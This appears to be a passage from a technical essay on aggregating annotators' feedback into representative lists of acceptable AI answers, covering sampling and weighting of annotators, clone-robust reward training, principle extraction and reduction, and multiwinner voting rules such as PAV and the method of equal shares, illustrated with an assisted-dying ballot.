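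Delegation could give a few people most of the influence. If 1,200 stakeholders delegate to 12 people and each delegate's judgement is weighted by the votes they hold, the quota is 400 votes. One popular delegate could reach it alone and claim a place on the list, even if many of their voters never considered the question. Organisers can detect this by counting each delegate's votes. It is harder to tell whether a representative chosen for general good sense shares the voters' views on assisted dying.

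### Juries composed on purpose

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets someone decide openly who should have a say, instead of using a lottery. The researchers worked with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time, which majority labels would hide.

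Their system works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a comment that nobody has rated, from the text, the annotator's earlier ratings and the groups to which the annotator belongs.
2. A practitioner, such as the moderator of an online forum, fills 12 seats by description, for example six women and six men, or four seats for Black women when a comment concerns a Black woman.
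3. The system draws many juries that fit the description and predicts every juror's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages, along with how much the juries differed.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators to compose juries. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times as high as in the dataset, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of these jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone.

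Anyone can inspect a jury's composition and object to it, and a practitioner can change it without collecting new data. The 14% figure shows that composition matters, but not that the new classifications were better. The jurors' votes are themselves predictions, and their errors may be larger for groups with few annotators.

A more basic worry is that whoever picks the jury can pick it to get a preferred verdict. Coyne places jury learning under authority, but a jury picked by one practitioner isn't the random or representative group that Coyne's account of authority requires. Gordon and colleagues describe a fictional forum whose members agree on the jury together, which would partly meet the objection. Their system can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse a verdict. If changing one seat is enough, the choice of jury probably decided the verdict.

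### How much groups disagree

To compare these methods, a developer needs to know how far people's opinions depend on their backgrounds. PRISM links people's ratings of AI answers to their backgrounds. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, described themselves and their values and then talked to language models, usually in six conversations. Two were about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. PRISM collected 8,011 conversations this way in late 2023. The models are long out of date, but the differences between the people who rated them are still informative.

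The models' rankings varied by participants' region. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, Mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 four places lower in the US. Some of this variation may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues also found that random samples of 100 people disagreed considerably about which of the top ten models was best. Differences in what people asked about don't fully explain the differences in their preferences, which remained even among participants who asked more or less the same question, such as whether God exists.

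Kirk and colleagues then tested how well a model chosen by one group suits everybody else. They drew small groups from the UK and US samples, picked the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited other people. Smaller groups chose worse models more often. In the US sample, models chosen by groups of 100 men suited the whole population less well than models chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants, however, chose models that suited non-white participants worse but the population as a whole slightly better, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups.

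No model satisfied most people. The most popular in the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice out of four models.

Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is larger than PRISM. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. They can't do this with PRISM because it has one annotator per prompt.

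Zhang and colleagues also ran a separate, nationally representative survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had written or selected three of the answers to express opposite values or a balance between them: traditional against secular, and economic and physical security against self-expression. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial number fell clearly on each side of both divides. Nearly all of the 21 models the researchers tested in English leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and the models' range covered only 41% of the human scores.

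Nationality is therefore a fairly weak predictor of which answer a person will accept. The PRISM results do show differences between groups, which is a good reason to recruit widely. But a sample with the right number of Indians and Italians, or of men and women, can still miss a large group of people who share an opinion but have little else in common.

### Equal and unequal weights

The developer can correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. Suppose that a random sample of 12 includes three members of the 40% group and nine other people. The developer can count each of the three as 4.8/3 = 1.6 people and each of the nine as 7.2/9 = 0.8. The total is still 12, but the group now counts as 4.8 and regains its place on the list. Giving annotators these unequal weights treats the stakeholders they represent equally. Weighting becomes risky when the sample includes very few members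 of the group. If there were only one, that person would count as 4.8 people and could claim a place on the list alone, however unusual his or her opinions.

Other reasons for unequal weights are more contentious. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving more say to LGBTQ+ annotators on comments about LGBTQ+ issues, and to doctors with particular training when doctors disagree about a scan. The specially trained doctors would get more say because they know more, and the annotators may get it partly for that reason and partly because they have more to lose. Coyne also mentions the view that minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to qualify for representation.

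Giving some people more weight means giving others less. On the assisted-dying ballot, the two people who approve only of E could reach the quota if each counted as two. To keep the total at 12, each of the other ten would count as 0.8. D's four supporters would then count as 3.2 in total and lose their claim to a place. The developer might be able to defend that, for example if E's supporters were terminally ill and the others were not, but it would need to give the reason before seeing who gains.

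Bachmann and colleagues argue that the right weights may differ between stages of development and that the public should set them, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone must then decide how to weight the council's members. Equal weights are the natural choice because nobody has to judge whose stake is larger. They seem the safest default for a list presented as authoritative, with departures only to correct an unrepresentative sample or for reasons the developer has published in advance.

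### People whom nobody can ask

Some stakeholders can't fill in a ballot. Conitzer and colleagues mention small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to elicit, and suggest dedicated representatives might speak for them. Bachmann and colleagues propose advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators as intermediaries for members of the public who lack the technical knowledge to take part.

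Advocates for infants can't consult them as advocates for adults can, so they have to judge the infants' interests. This makes their role closer to giving expert evidence than to voting. The quota also doesn't help decide how many seats such advocates should have, because counting every animal as a stakeholder would leave people with almost none.

The system with 1,000 simulated individuals that Kraiczy and colleagues describe could include people who never took part, but simulation may be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how well language models predict citizens' choices between policy proposals. Three of the models, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B, predicted younger participants' choices slightly but significantly better than older participants'. The researchers could measure this gap only because the citizens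 had also answered for themselves.

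## Choosing the candidates and the question to ask

Annotators who represent the stakeholders well can still choose only among the candidates the developer shows them. If none of the five answers on the assisted-dying ballot had declined the question, D's four supporters would have had nothing to approve, and no voting rule could have put an answer they approved of on the list.

### Sampling answers from a model

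Most developers ask annotators to judge a few answers written by people or a model. Conitzer and colleagues also consider treating every possible answer as a candidate and asking annotators to write the one they prefer. This avoids limiting the choice in advance, but it takes far more of each person's time.

Sampling answers from a model takes little effort, but it can easily miss a rare behaviour. If a model gives its own opinion on assisted dying in 1% of its answers, a sample of five has about a 5% chance of containing an opinion, and a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance. The larger sample would probably also contain dozens of near-identical overviews of the debate. Drawing on several models may not help much, since the models that Zhang and colleagues tested covered less than half the range of human opinion. The developer can instead request particular kinds of answer, such as one that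 declines and one that takes a side, but then whoever writes those requests decides which behaviours people can vote for.

### How near-duplicates change the result

Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing where to eat, in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% prefer an Indian one. Someone then points out that the Chinese restaurant has two floors and lists them as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, so each floor gets 26% of the first choices. If the option with the most first choices wins, the group now goes to the Indian restaurant, although nobody has changed their mind about the food.

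In social choice theory, two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them the same way against every other candidate. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a clone of one candidate never changes whether any other candidate wins. Conitzer and colleagues note that the Borda count, which standard reward training follows, badly violates this condition.

Adding a reworded copy of C can change the winner in the earlier example, where 23 annotators ranked A, B and C. C won that Borda count with 25 points to B's 24. Suppose the annotators split evenly between C and its copy. B gains 13 points, because the 13 people who prefer B to C also prefer B to the copy. C gains only 11.5, half of 23. B now wins by 37 to 36.5, and a fitted reward model would score B about 0.02 above C. If all 23 annotators instead slightly preferred C to its copy, the copy would help C, which would gain 23 points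 and win by 48 to 37.

### Giving crowded answers less weight

A developer can delete exact copies, but answers that differ by a few words are harder to deal with. Halpern and colleagues describe a formal requirement for this case, robustness to approximate clones. It starts from a measure of the distance between answers. Suppose the developer adds a new answer y′ very close to an existing answer y. A robust method must then meet two conditions:

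- y and y′ receive nearly the same reward.
- The rewards of all the existing answers barely change.

More precisely, for any tolerance δ > 0 there must be a distance ε > 0 such that none of these differences exceeds δ whenever y′ is within ε of y.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward training fails this test and propose a weighted loss that passes it. Each answer y gets a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. The new loss is

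L(r) = −Σ w(y) · w(y′) · P(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (c/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

The first sum runs over all pairs of different candidates. The second penalizes large rewards, and the developer sets the strength of this penalty with c.

If the answers lie on a line from 0 to 1, two answers at 0.2 and 0.8 each have weight 0.5. Adding a near-copy at 0.82 takes weight only from the answer at 0.8, so the weights become 0.5, 0.31 and 0.19. In the 23-annotator example, if A, B and C start with equal weights and the copy takes half of C's, C returns to first place with its original lead.

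The researchers also trained neural networks with both losses, and near-duplicates affected the networks trained with the standard loss significantly more. Their guarantee assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as the answers change, so it doesn't cover the case where all 23 annotators prefer C to an almost identical copy.

The result also depends on the measure of distance. This measure usually relies on an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. An embedding might place "assisted dying should be legal" close to "assisted dying should not be legal" because the sentences share nearly all their words. The weighted loss would then treat opposite opinions as versions of one answer. An odd answer far from all the others may also get a large weight and count as a frequent rival in every other answer's score.

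According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies of a candidate do not affect maximal lotteries, but approximate copies can, however close they are. Suppose X beats Y by 501 votes to 499, so the lottery always picks X. If a slight rewording of Y wins over two of X's supporters, and most people also prefer it to the original Y, the lottery always picks the reworded version instead.

### Merging the three overviews

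The three most approved candidates on the assisted-dying ballot are all overviews, so a list of those three contains nothing that six of the 12 annotators accept. If the developer merges the overviews into one candidate before counting, the annotators' marks stay the same, but the totals become six for the overview, four for declining and two for giving an opinion. All three now go on the list, and every annotator approves of something on it.

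Merging has also left three candidates for three places, so all of them get a place however the annotators vote, even E, whose two supporters fall short of the quota. The developer could look for more candidates that differ from these, or shorten the list to two, the overview and D, which would satisfy 10 of the 12 annotators.

Someone still has to decide which candidates are the same. Similar wording is an unreliable test, as the two sentences about legalisation show. Similar votes can mislead too, because the same six people might approve both an answer that explains the law and one that suggests talking to a doctor. It seems safest to merge only answers that have similar wording and that the same people approve.

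### Extracting principles from choices and reasons

Candidate principles can come from existing feedback. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* describes the steps of inverse constitutional AI, which infers principles from pairwise choices:

1. A language model reads pairs of answers, sees which one the annotator chose, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. Clustering groups similar proposals. In the paper's experiments, this reduced 400 proposals to 100.
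3. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records which answer it favours, or that it does not apply.
4. The developer keeps the principles that best reproduce people's choices.

Across three datasets, a language model using the resulting principles picked the answer people had chosen in 64.5% of new cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then tried discarding weak proposals early and rewriting doubtful ones using examples where they had succeeded or failed. This raised the figure to 65.5%, a gain within the margin of error. They also found that lists with quite different content could reproduce the choices equally well, so a good score does not show that annotators had those principles in mind.

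Models also differ in how they interpret a principle. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when the same model judged twice. An annotator who approves a principle may therefore understand it differently from the model that applies it.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a choice without a reason can mislead. A user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both candidate answers were polite requests for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one, writing that the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase in English, seemed snarky and dismissive. A model given only the choice might instead infer that people like detail.

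Their method therefore draws on the reasons annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, a dataset of compared answers. It also uses statements about how an AI should behave, which PRISM participants wrote before using any of the models. A language model rewrites each text as one or more principles, a clustering algorithm groups them, and the model summarises the most central ones in each cluster. For the PRISM statements, the researchers used a clustering method designed to keep different groups' values represented. The final list of ten principles takes five from each source.

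Words connected with fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, and words connected with safety appeared in 10.7% and 2.5% respectively. Bell and colleagues explain that annotators rarely need to mention a principle that a model already follows. A developer who collects principles only from everyday comparisons may therefore miss those that matter in rare and dangerous cases.

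Bell and colleagues compared their list with one from inverse constitutional AI by showing both to 51 people. For personal use, 41 preferred the new list and ten preferred the other. For governing AI across the US population, 40 preferred the new list and ten the other, with one tie. Another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time. Ratings hardly differed between the lists, though the principles from inverse constitutional AI scored slightly higher on fairness.

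These results raise a concern about any procedure in which annotators approve principles separately, because their approval of each principle may not show how much they value the combination. The test is limited because only one of the two lists drew on the PRISM statements, so it partly compares datasets. Bell and colleagues call the output a candidate constitution, which stakeholders should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on it.

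### Cutting 58 principles to 15

A long list of principles usually contains many that lead to the same choices. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes this redundancy with a method psychologists use to shorten questionnaires. A model, Llama-3-8B, chooses between two answers in each of several hundred conversations, once under each principle. The method then builds a graph that links principles leading to similar choices. It keeps the principles that duplicate no other, stay in the same cluster when the analysis is repeated on resampled data, and have reasonably strong links to the rest.

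The method reduced 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution to 15. The researchers then trained one model on the full set and one on the reduced set, and compared both with the model they started from.

| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated safety, such as refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
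| Handling requests for misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter list did about as well as the longer one, and clearly better in the first test. For safety training of this kind, most of the 58 principles seem to have added little.

The method may still be an unfair way to shorten a ballot. It can run without any data on what people prefer, so it may remove a principle that many annotators would have approved. It also drops principles with weak links to the others, which could easily include an unusual principle that matters to a minority. Two principles that agree in a few hundred conversations may still conflict in a rare case.

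The wording of candidate principles also matters. Kyrychenko and colleagues had Llama-3-8B apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations and compared its choices with people's. The odds of a match were 27% higher for principles that described what to do than for those that described what to avoid, enough to raise a 55% match rate to about 61%. Two developers with the same idea could therefore propose noticeably different candidates.

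### What one comparison leaves out

Conitzer and colleagues suggest three tests for a question put to annotators. People should find it natural to answer, the answer should reveal something about their values, and the developer should be able to train on it. An open text box passes the first two but is difficult to train on directly. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically passes the first and third, but reveals nothing about their values.

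Comparisons pass all three tests reasonably well, but if each annotator makes only one, we can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is deeply divided. For example, with three answers X, Y and Z, every pair splits 50–50 if everyone is indifferent and picks at random. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half the people rank the answers X, Z, Y and the other half rank them Y, Z, X.

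| What each annotator does | Everyone indifferent | Two opposed halves |
|---|---|---|
| Compares one pair | 50–50 for every pair | 50–50 for every pair |
| Compares X with Z, then Y with Z | 25% pick Z twice, 50% once, 25% never | Everyone picks Z exactly once |
| Picks the best of all three | One third each | X 50%, Y 50%, Z 0% |

The difference matters for a short list. One answer is enough for the indifferent population, but the divided one may need both X and Y, or perhaps Z as a compromise. If each annotator makes only one comparison, adding a million more annotators wouldn't help distinguish the two populations.

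A second comparison helps because it links two choices by the same person. Halpern and colleagues model each person's reward as a weighted sum of known features of an answer. They report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are then enough to recover how many people hold each set of preferences. They report a similar result for best-of-three questions in a related model. The two-comparison method works only if the dataset links each choice to an annotator, which not all datasets do. Annotators also get tired and make mistakes, so a developer would probably need more questions than the theory suggests.

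The missing information affects the choice of answer as well as the length of the list. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, and half the population prefers each. A developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off would choose the first, but cannot identify it from one comparison per person.

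Ratings show strength of preference more directly. An annotator who rates X at 90 and Y at 20 has a stronger preference than one who rates them at 60 and 55. But people use scales differently, so one person's 60 may express the same opinion as another's 80. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time an annotator takes to choose may also indicate, less directly, how strong the preference is.

### Different bars for "acceptable"

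Approvals are the best fit for making a list of acceptable behaviours, because annotators judge each candidate separately and can reject them all. However, each annotator decides how good an answer must be to count as acceptable.

Suppose D's four supporters on the assisted-dying ballot privately rate declining at 90 out of 100 and the overviews at 50. If they approve anything above 60, the ballot is unchanged. If they approve anything from 50 up, each overview has ten approvals instead of six, and more than half of the annotators now accept A, B and C. A list of the three overviews also provides justified representation, since D's supporters now approve something on it. The developer therefore has good reason to include D under the first threshold and much less under the second, even though the supporters' opinions are the same.

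It is better to describe the standard for approval in the question than to require everyone to approve the same number of candidates, which would erase real differences between tolerant and demanding people. "Would you be satisfied with this answer?" sets a high standard, while "Would you object if the assistant gave this answer to someone else?" sets a much lower one. The developer can also show everyone the same few example answers first and explain which ones meet the standard.

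The question should also make clear to annotators whose use of the assistant they are judging. When Bell and colleagues asked people to explain their preferences between the two constitutions, seven mentioned fairness when the question was about personal use, and 13 did when it was about governing AI for the whole country. Mentions of tone fell from nine to five. The overall preference hardly changed in that survey, but it might change on a more divisive subject.

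### Ballots that cover only a few candidates

People can't read hundreds of candidates carefully. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, the average participant voted on only about 3% of the statements. A missing vote usually means the person never saw the statement, so the developer shouldn't count it as a rejection. A statement that 80 of 100 viewers approved has more support than one that 300 of 1,000 viewers approved, if the developer chose each statement's viewers at random.

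To build a list that reaches many people, the developer needs some annotators to judge both the overviews and D. If separate groups judge them, the developer learns the approval rate of each, but not whether the people who approve D already approve an overview.

*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) studies how many queries it takes to choose a list that gives as many annotators as possible at least one item they approve of. Each query is one annotator's judgement of one candidate. If the developer fixes all the queries in advance, the number needed to get close to the best guarantee of any fast method grows at least as fast as m², where m is the number of candidates. If later queries can depend on earlier answers, the number grows only slightly faster than m.

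The adaptive method builds the list one item at a time. In each round, it shows small batches of candidates to randomly chosen annotators. Every batch includes the items already on the list, so the method can estimate how many people who approve of none of those items would approve of each new candidate. It then adds the candidate with the highest estimate. With 1,000 candidates, a list of eight and batches of 20, one version of the method's guarantee requires 432,920 queries. That is about 43 for each of 10,000 annotators, who would otherwise have to judge 1,000 candidates each.

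In practice, far fewer may be enough. Lindeboom and colleagues tested the method and a more elaborate one on 18 datasets from Polis, a platform where participants vote on one another's statements, and on 100 artificial elections. When each person judged an average of one batch of 20, the lists reached between 85% and 95% as many people as lists based on complete ballots. When 10% of the answers were also wrong, the figure fell to between 70% and 80%, but five batches per person brought it back to between 85% and 95%. The Polis participants had left most statements unjudged, so the results depend partly on how well the researchers filled in the missing votes.

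Giving large groups their proportional share of the list takes more information. Lindeboom and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a stronger version of justified representation takes at least on the order of m¹¹ queries if the questions are fixed in advance. With an adaptive method, the number of queries again grows only slightly faster than m, but it also grows with the sixth power of the list's length, which is a factor of 262,144 for a list of eight.

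Adaptive questioning gives the first annotators extra influence, because their answers determine which candidates later annotators see together. If the first sample happens to contain few of D's supporters, the method may give another candidate a place that D would have won with a larger sample. The developer can reduce this risk by drawing a new random sample in every round, as Lindeboom and colleagues do, and by asking more people in the early rounds, when mistakes affect all the later choices.

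## Choosing the voting rule that makes the list

Even with complete ballots from well-chosen annotators, the list depends on the voting rule. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) groups multi-winner rules by three aims: picking candidates that are each popular, picking candidates that differ from one another, and giving groups of voters a share of the list in proportion to their size. On the assisted-dying ballot, these aims lead to three different lists.

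In the formulas below, W is a list and uᵢ(W) is the number of candidates on it that annotator i approves.

### Counting approvals

Approval voting selects the k candidates with the most approvals, which maximises the sum of uᵢ(W) over all annotators. On the ballot, these are the three overviews, and half the annotators approve none of them.

Lackner and Maly (2022) defend this way of choosing in *Approval-Based Shortlisting*. If approvals are rough measurements of quality, then under reasonable assumptions the most approved candidates are the most likely to be the best. The argument works well when annotators supply evidence, for example about which of five answers describes the law correctly. It is much weaker for assisted dying, where D's four supporters want something else and haven't misjudged the overviews.

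A threshold rule has no fixed k. It lists every candidate that at least a set share of annotators approve. A threshold of one half lists A, B and C, and a threshold of one third adds D. Lackner and Maly instead require more than the set share, which excludes D at one third and leaves the list empty at one half. With 12 annotators, each vote is more than eight percentage points, so the developer should choose between "at least" and "more than" before seeing the ballots.

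The threshold is the only rule discussed here that guarantees a minimum level of support for every item, but it does not keep near-duplicates off the list. If the developer had sampled ten overviews instead of three, the threshold of one third would have produced a list of 11 answers, ten of them much the same.

### Covering as many annotators as possible

The Chamberlin–Courant rule maximises the number of annotators who approve at least one item on the list:

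CC(W) = number of annotators i with uᵢ(W) ≥ 1

One overview plus D and E covers all 12 annotators. Two overviews plus D would cover 10, and three overviews only 6. Once one overview is on the list, another adds nothing to the score, so the rule avoids near-duplicates without anyone having to identify them. This is a considerable advantage when the candidates are answers sampled from a model.

The rule also gives E's two supporters as many places as the six who approve the overviews. In *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026) argue that this can be right for AI alignment and online deliberation, where showing the range of opinion may matter more than showing how common each opinion is. They add that people are more likely to trust a process, and to take part again, if they can see that it considered their input. But if the list still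 has room after covering most people, one careless annotator's approval could give the last place to a candidate that hardly anyone wants. A developer could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of approvals.

Finding the best list under this rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A greedy method repeatedly adds the candidate that covers the most annotators not yet covered. On the ballot it picks an overview (six annotators), then D (four), then E (two), and these three make the best possible list. In general, the greedy method covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the number of annotators that the best list would cover. Chingoma and colleagues note that no fast method can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

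### Proportional approval voting

Thiele proposed a compromise between these rules in 1895. Proportional approval voting (PAV) counts an annotator's first approved item on the list as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on. It chooses the list with the highest total:

PAV(W) = Σ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/uᵢ(W))

An annotator who approves nothing on the list contributes zero.

| List | From the overviews' six supporters | From D's four | From E's two | Score |
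|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| A, B, D | 6 × (1 + 1/2) = 9 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| A, B, E | 6 × (1 + 1/2) = 9 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| A, D, E | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The winning list has two overviews and D. The list's score is the same whichever two overviews it includes, so the developer needs a way to break the tie.

Approval voting, Chamberlin–Courant and PAV are all Thiele methods, and differ only in the weights they give to an annotator's first, second and third approved items on the list. The weights are 1, 1, 1 for approval voting, 1, 0, 0 for Chamberlin–Courant and 1, 1/2, 1/3 for PAV. On the ballot, a second weight below 1/3 gives one overview with D and E, while a third weight above 2/3 gives three overviews. Weights between these extremes give two overviews and D, so PAV's result doesn't depend on its exact fractions.

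Those fractions make the rule proportional. When a group of g people who already have s places on the list gets another, the score rises by g/(s + 1). A second place for the six supporters of the overviews therefore adds 6/2 = 3, and a first place for E's two supporters adds 2/1 = 2. If the groups don't overlap, as here, the rule is the same as the d'Hondt method, which many countries use to divide parliamentary seats among parties.

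PAV's result is hard to defend if A and B differ only on the surface. PAV gives the second overview half the value of the first, but the people who support both gain almost nothing from the second, and E's supporters lose a place on the list. If one overview covered the law and the other the ethics, it would be worth including both. PAV therefore works best after the developer has merged near-duplicates.

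PAV is also NP-hard. A computer can immediately check all ten possible lists on this ballot, and even the 30 million lists of ten from 30 candidates are manageable, but 100 candidates give about 17 trillion. Peters, Vaish and Yadav (2026) analyse a much faster version in *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees*. It starts with any list and keeps swapping one listed candidate for an unlisted one as long as each swap raises the score by at least a small set amount. If it starts with A, B and C, swapping C for D raises the score from 11 to 13, and no further swap raises it.

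The swapping method keeps PAV's main proportionality guarantees, but its score can be as low as two thirds of the best. Peters and colleagues get a better starting list by solving an easier problem, in which candidates can be partly on the list, and rounding the solution. This guarantees about 79% of the best score, the most that any fast method can guarantee unless P = NP. Lackner and Skowron describe a free Python library that computes the basic rule, so developers needn't write it themselves.

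### The method of equal shares

The method of equal shares, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020, gives each annotator the same amount of imaginary money to spend on the list. In one convenient version, each annotator gets one unit, and the price of a place is the number of annotators divided by the number of places. On the ballot, each place costs four units, so the 12 annotators together have just enough for three places.

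1. Find the unlisted candidates whose supporters have enough money left to pay the price.
2. For each of these, split the price equally among the supporters. Anyone who has less than an equal share pays what they have, and the others cover the rest.
3. Add the candidate for which the largest individual payment is smallest, and deduct the payments.
4. Repeat until no group of supporters can afford another candidate.

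An overview would cost each of its six supporters 2/3 of a unit, while D would cost each of its four supporters 1, so the method picks an overview first. The overview's supporters have 1/3 each left, or two units in total, which isn't enough for a second overview. D's supporters then spend all their money on D. E's two supporters have only two units between them, so the method stops with one overview and D. The remaining four units are exactly enough for another place, but the people who hold them don't agree on a candidate.

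The developer needs a separate completion rule to fill the third place. One option is to raise everyone's budget equally until a third candidate becomes affordable. A second overview becomes affordable when each annotator has a budget of 4/3, before E does at 2, so the result is the same as PAV's. If the developer instead gives the place to the candidate that covers the most new people, E gets it. Leaving the place empty is also defensible, because no remaining candidate has enough support to fill it under the original budgets.

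The method is fast, and a developer can show each annotator which items their share helped select. Participatory budgeting elections, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, already use it (Dong and Peters, 2026, *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*). But it may choose a list even when another would give some annotators more approved items and nobody fewer.

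Data from participatory budgeting elections suggest that proportional rules and approval voting often produce similar lists. Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, took real approval votes from these elections, ignored the projects' costs and set the list's length at half the number of projects. In many elections, equal shares chose more than 90% of the projects that approval voting chose. The long lists explain part of this overlap, since two random lists of that length would share about half their projects. The results could differ much more for a list of three answers to a divisive question.

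### What justified representation requires

Justified representation is a test for a list produced by any voting rule. It forbids leaving out a whole group of n/k annotators who approve the same candidate. Approval voting fails the test on this ballot because its list leaves out D's four supporters. Chamberlin–Courant, PAV and equal shares pass on this ballot and on every other.

For Chamberlin–Courant, which chooses the list that covers the most people, a short argument shows why. Suppose four annotators all approve some candidate c but approve nothing on a list of three. The list then covers at most the other eight people, so at least one of its candidates is the only listed item that two or fewer of them approve. Replacing that candidate with c would lose at most two people and gain four, so the rule wouldn't have chosen this list.

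Justified representation is a weak requirement for larger groups. Suppose E's two supporters approved the overviews instead, so that eight annotators supported the overviews and four supported D. The eight are two thirds of the annotators, but a list of A, D and E still satisfies justified representation, even though nobody now approves E. Researchers have therefore proposed stronger versions. In the table below, a group must have at least ℓ · n/k members to claim ℓ places.

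| Requirement | What the group must agree on | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional justified representation (PJR) | ℓ candidates that all members approve | Members between them approve at least ℓ items on the list |
| Extended justified representation (EJR) | ℓ candidates that all members approve | At least one member approves ℓ items on the list |
| EJR+ | One unlisted candidate that all members approve | At least one member approves ℓ items on the list |
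| The core | Any set of ℓ candidates that every member prefers to the list | No such group may exist |

In the definition of the core, a voter prefers one set of candidates to another if they approve more of its members. When eight people support the overviews, the list of A, D and E fails all four requirements, because the eight deserve two places and none of them approves two items on the list.

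On the original ballot, the stronger versions rule out no additional lists. Each annotator approves either all the overviews, only D, or only E, and Dong and Peters prove that PJR, EJR, EJR+ and the core accept exactly the same lists whenever groups have no approved options in common. Each group must get at least its share of the places, rounded down. The shares are 1.5 places for the overviews' supporters, 1 for D's and 0.5 for E's. The overviews and D are therefore guaranteed one place each, and the third can go to a second overview or to E, so the developer still has to choose between proportionality and coverage.

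### How the guarantees fall short

Dong and Peters found that a list can stop satisfying PJR and EJR because an annotator comes to like it more. Suppose 12 annotators are choosing a list of three answers from V, W, X and Y. Four approve V and W. The other eight approve X, and seven of them also approve Y. The list is V, W and Y.

The eight annotators are enough to claim two places, but X is the only answer they all approve, so under EJR and PJR they can claim only one, and the list passes. If the eighth person then also approves Y, the group agrees on two answers and can claim two places. Only Y is on the list, so the list now fails, although the only change is that somebody approves one more of its items. The list fails EJR+ both before and after, because eight people approve X, which is not on the list, and none of them approves two items that are. Dong and Peters argue that this makes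 EJR+ a better standard than EJR. EJR+ is also much easier to check, and both PAV and equal shares meet it.

A bland answer that everybody approves causes a different problem. Suppose the developer adds F, a short reply saying that the question is difficult and people disagree about it, and all 12 annotators approve it. Every list that includes F provides justified representation. The list of F and two overviews is even in the core, although it gives D's supporters only the bland reply. PAV gives that list a score of 17, the same as F with one overview and D. Equal shares, completed by raising the budgets, gives the third place to D because D's supporters have spent less.

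Chingoma and colleagues propose a requirement for such answers called distinctive representation. A list must provide justified representation, and exactly n/k annotators, rounded up, must approve each item. This is often impossible. On the original ballot, for example, only D has exactly four supporters. They therefore define a version that is always achievable. Roughly, a list meets it if no swap would bring an item's support closer to n/k while keeping justified representation. When F is a candidate, this version rejects every list that includes F. Whether that is an improvement depends on the developer's purpose. A developer looking for common ground would want F, because it is the only answer that all 12 people accept. Balanced justified representation instead assigns each annotator to one listed answer, so that a single popular answer can't count for everyone.

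A fixed quota can also exclude groups that fall just short of it. *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting* (Becker and Frank, 2025) describes an election with ten voters and two places, where the quota is five. One list satisfies justified representation even though it leaves out two groups of four, each of which agrees on a candidate. Another list would serve both groups. The core has the same weakness. In a second example, with 12 voters and three places, a list in the core leaves eight voters without any candidate they approve, because no four of them agree on a candidate.

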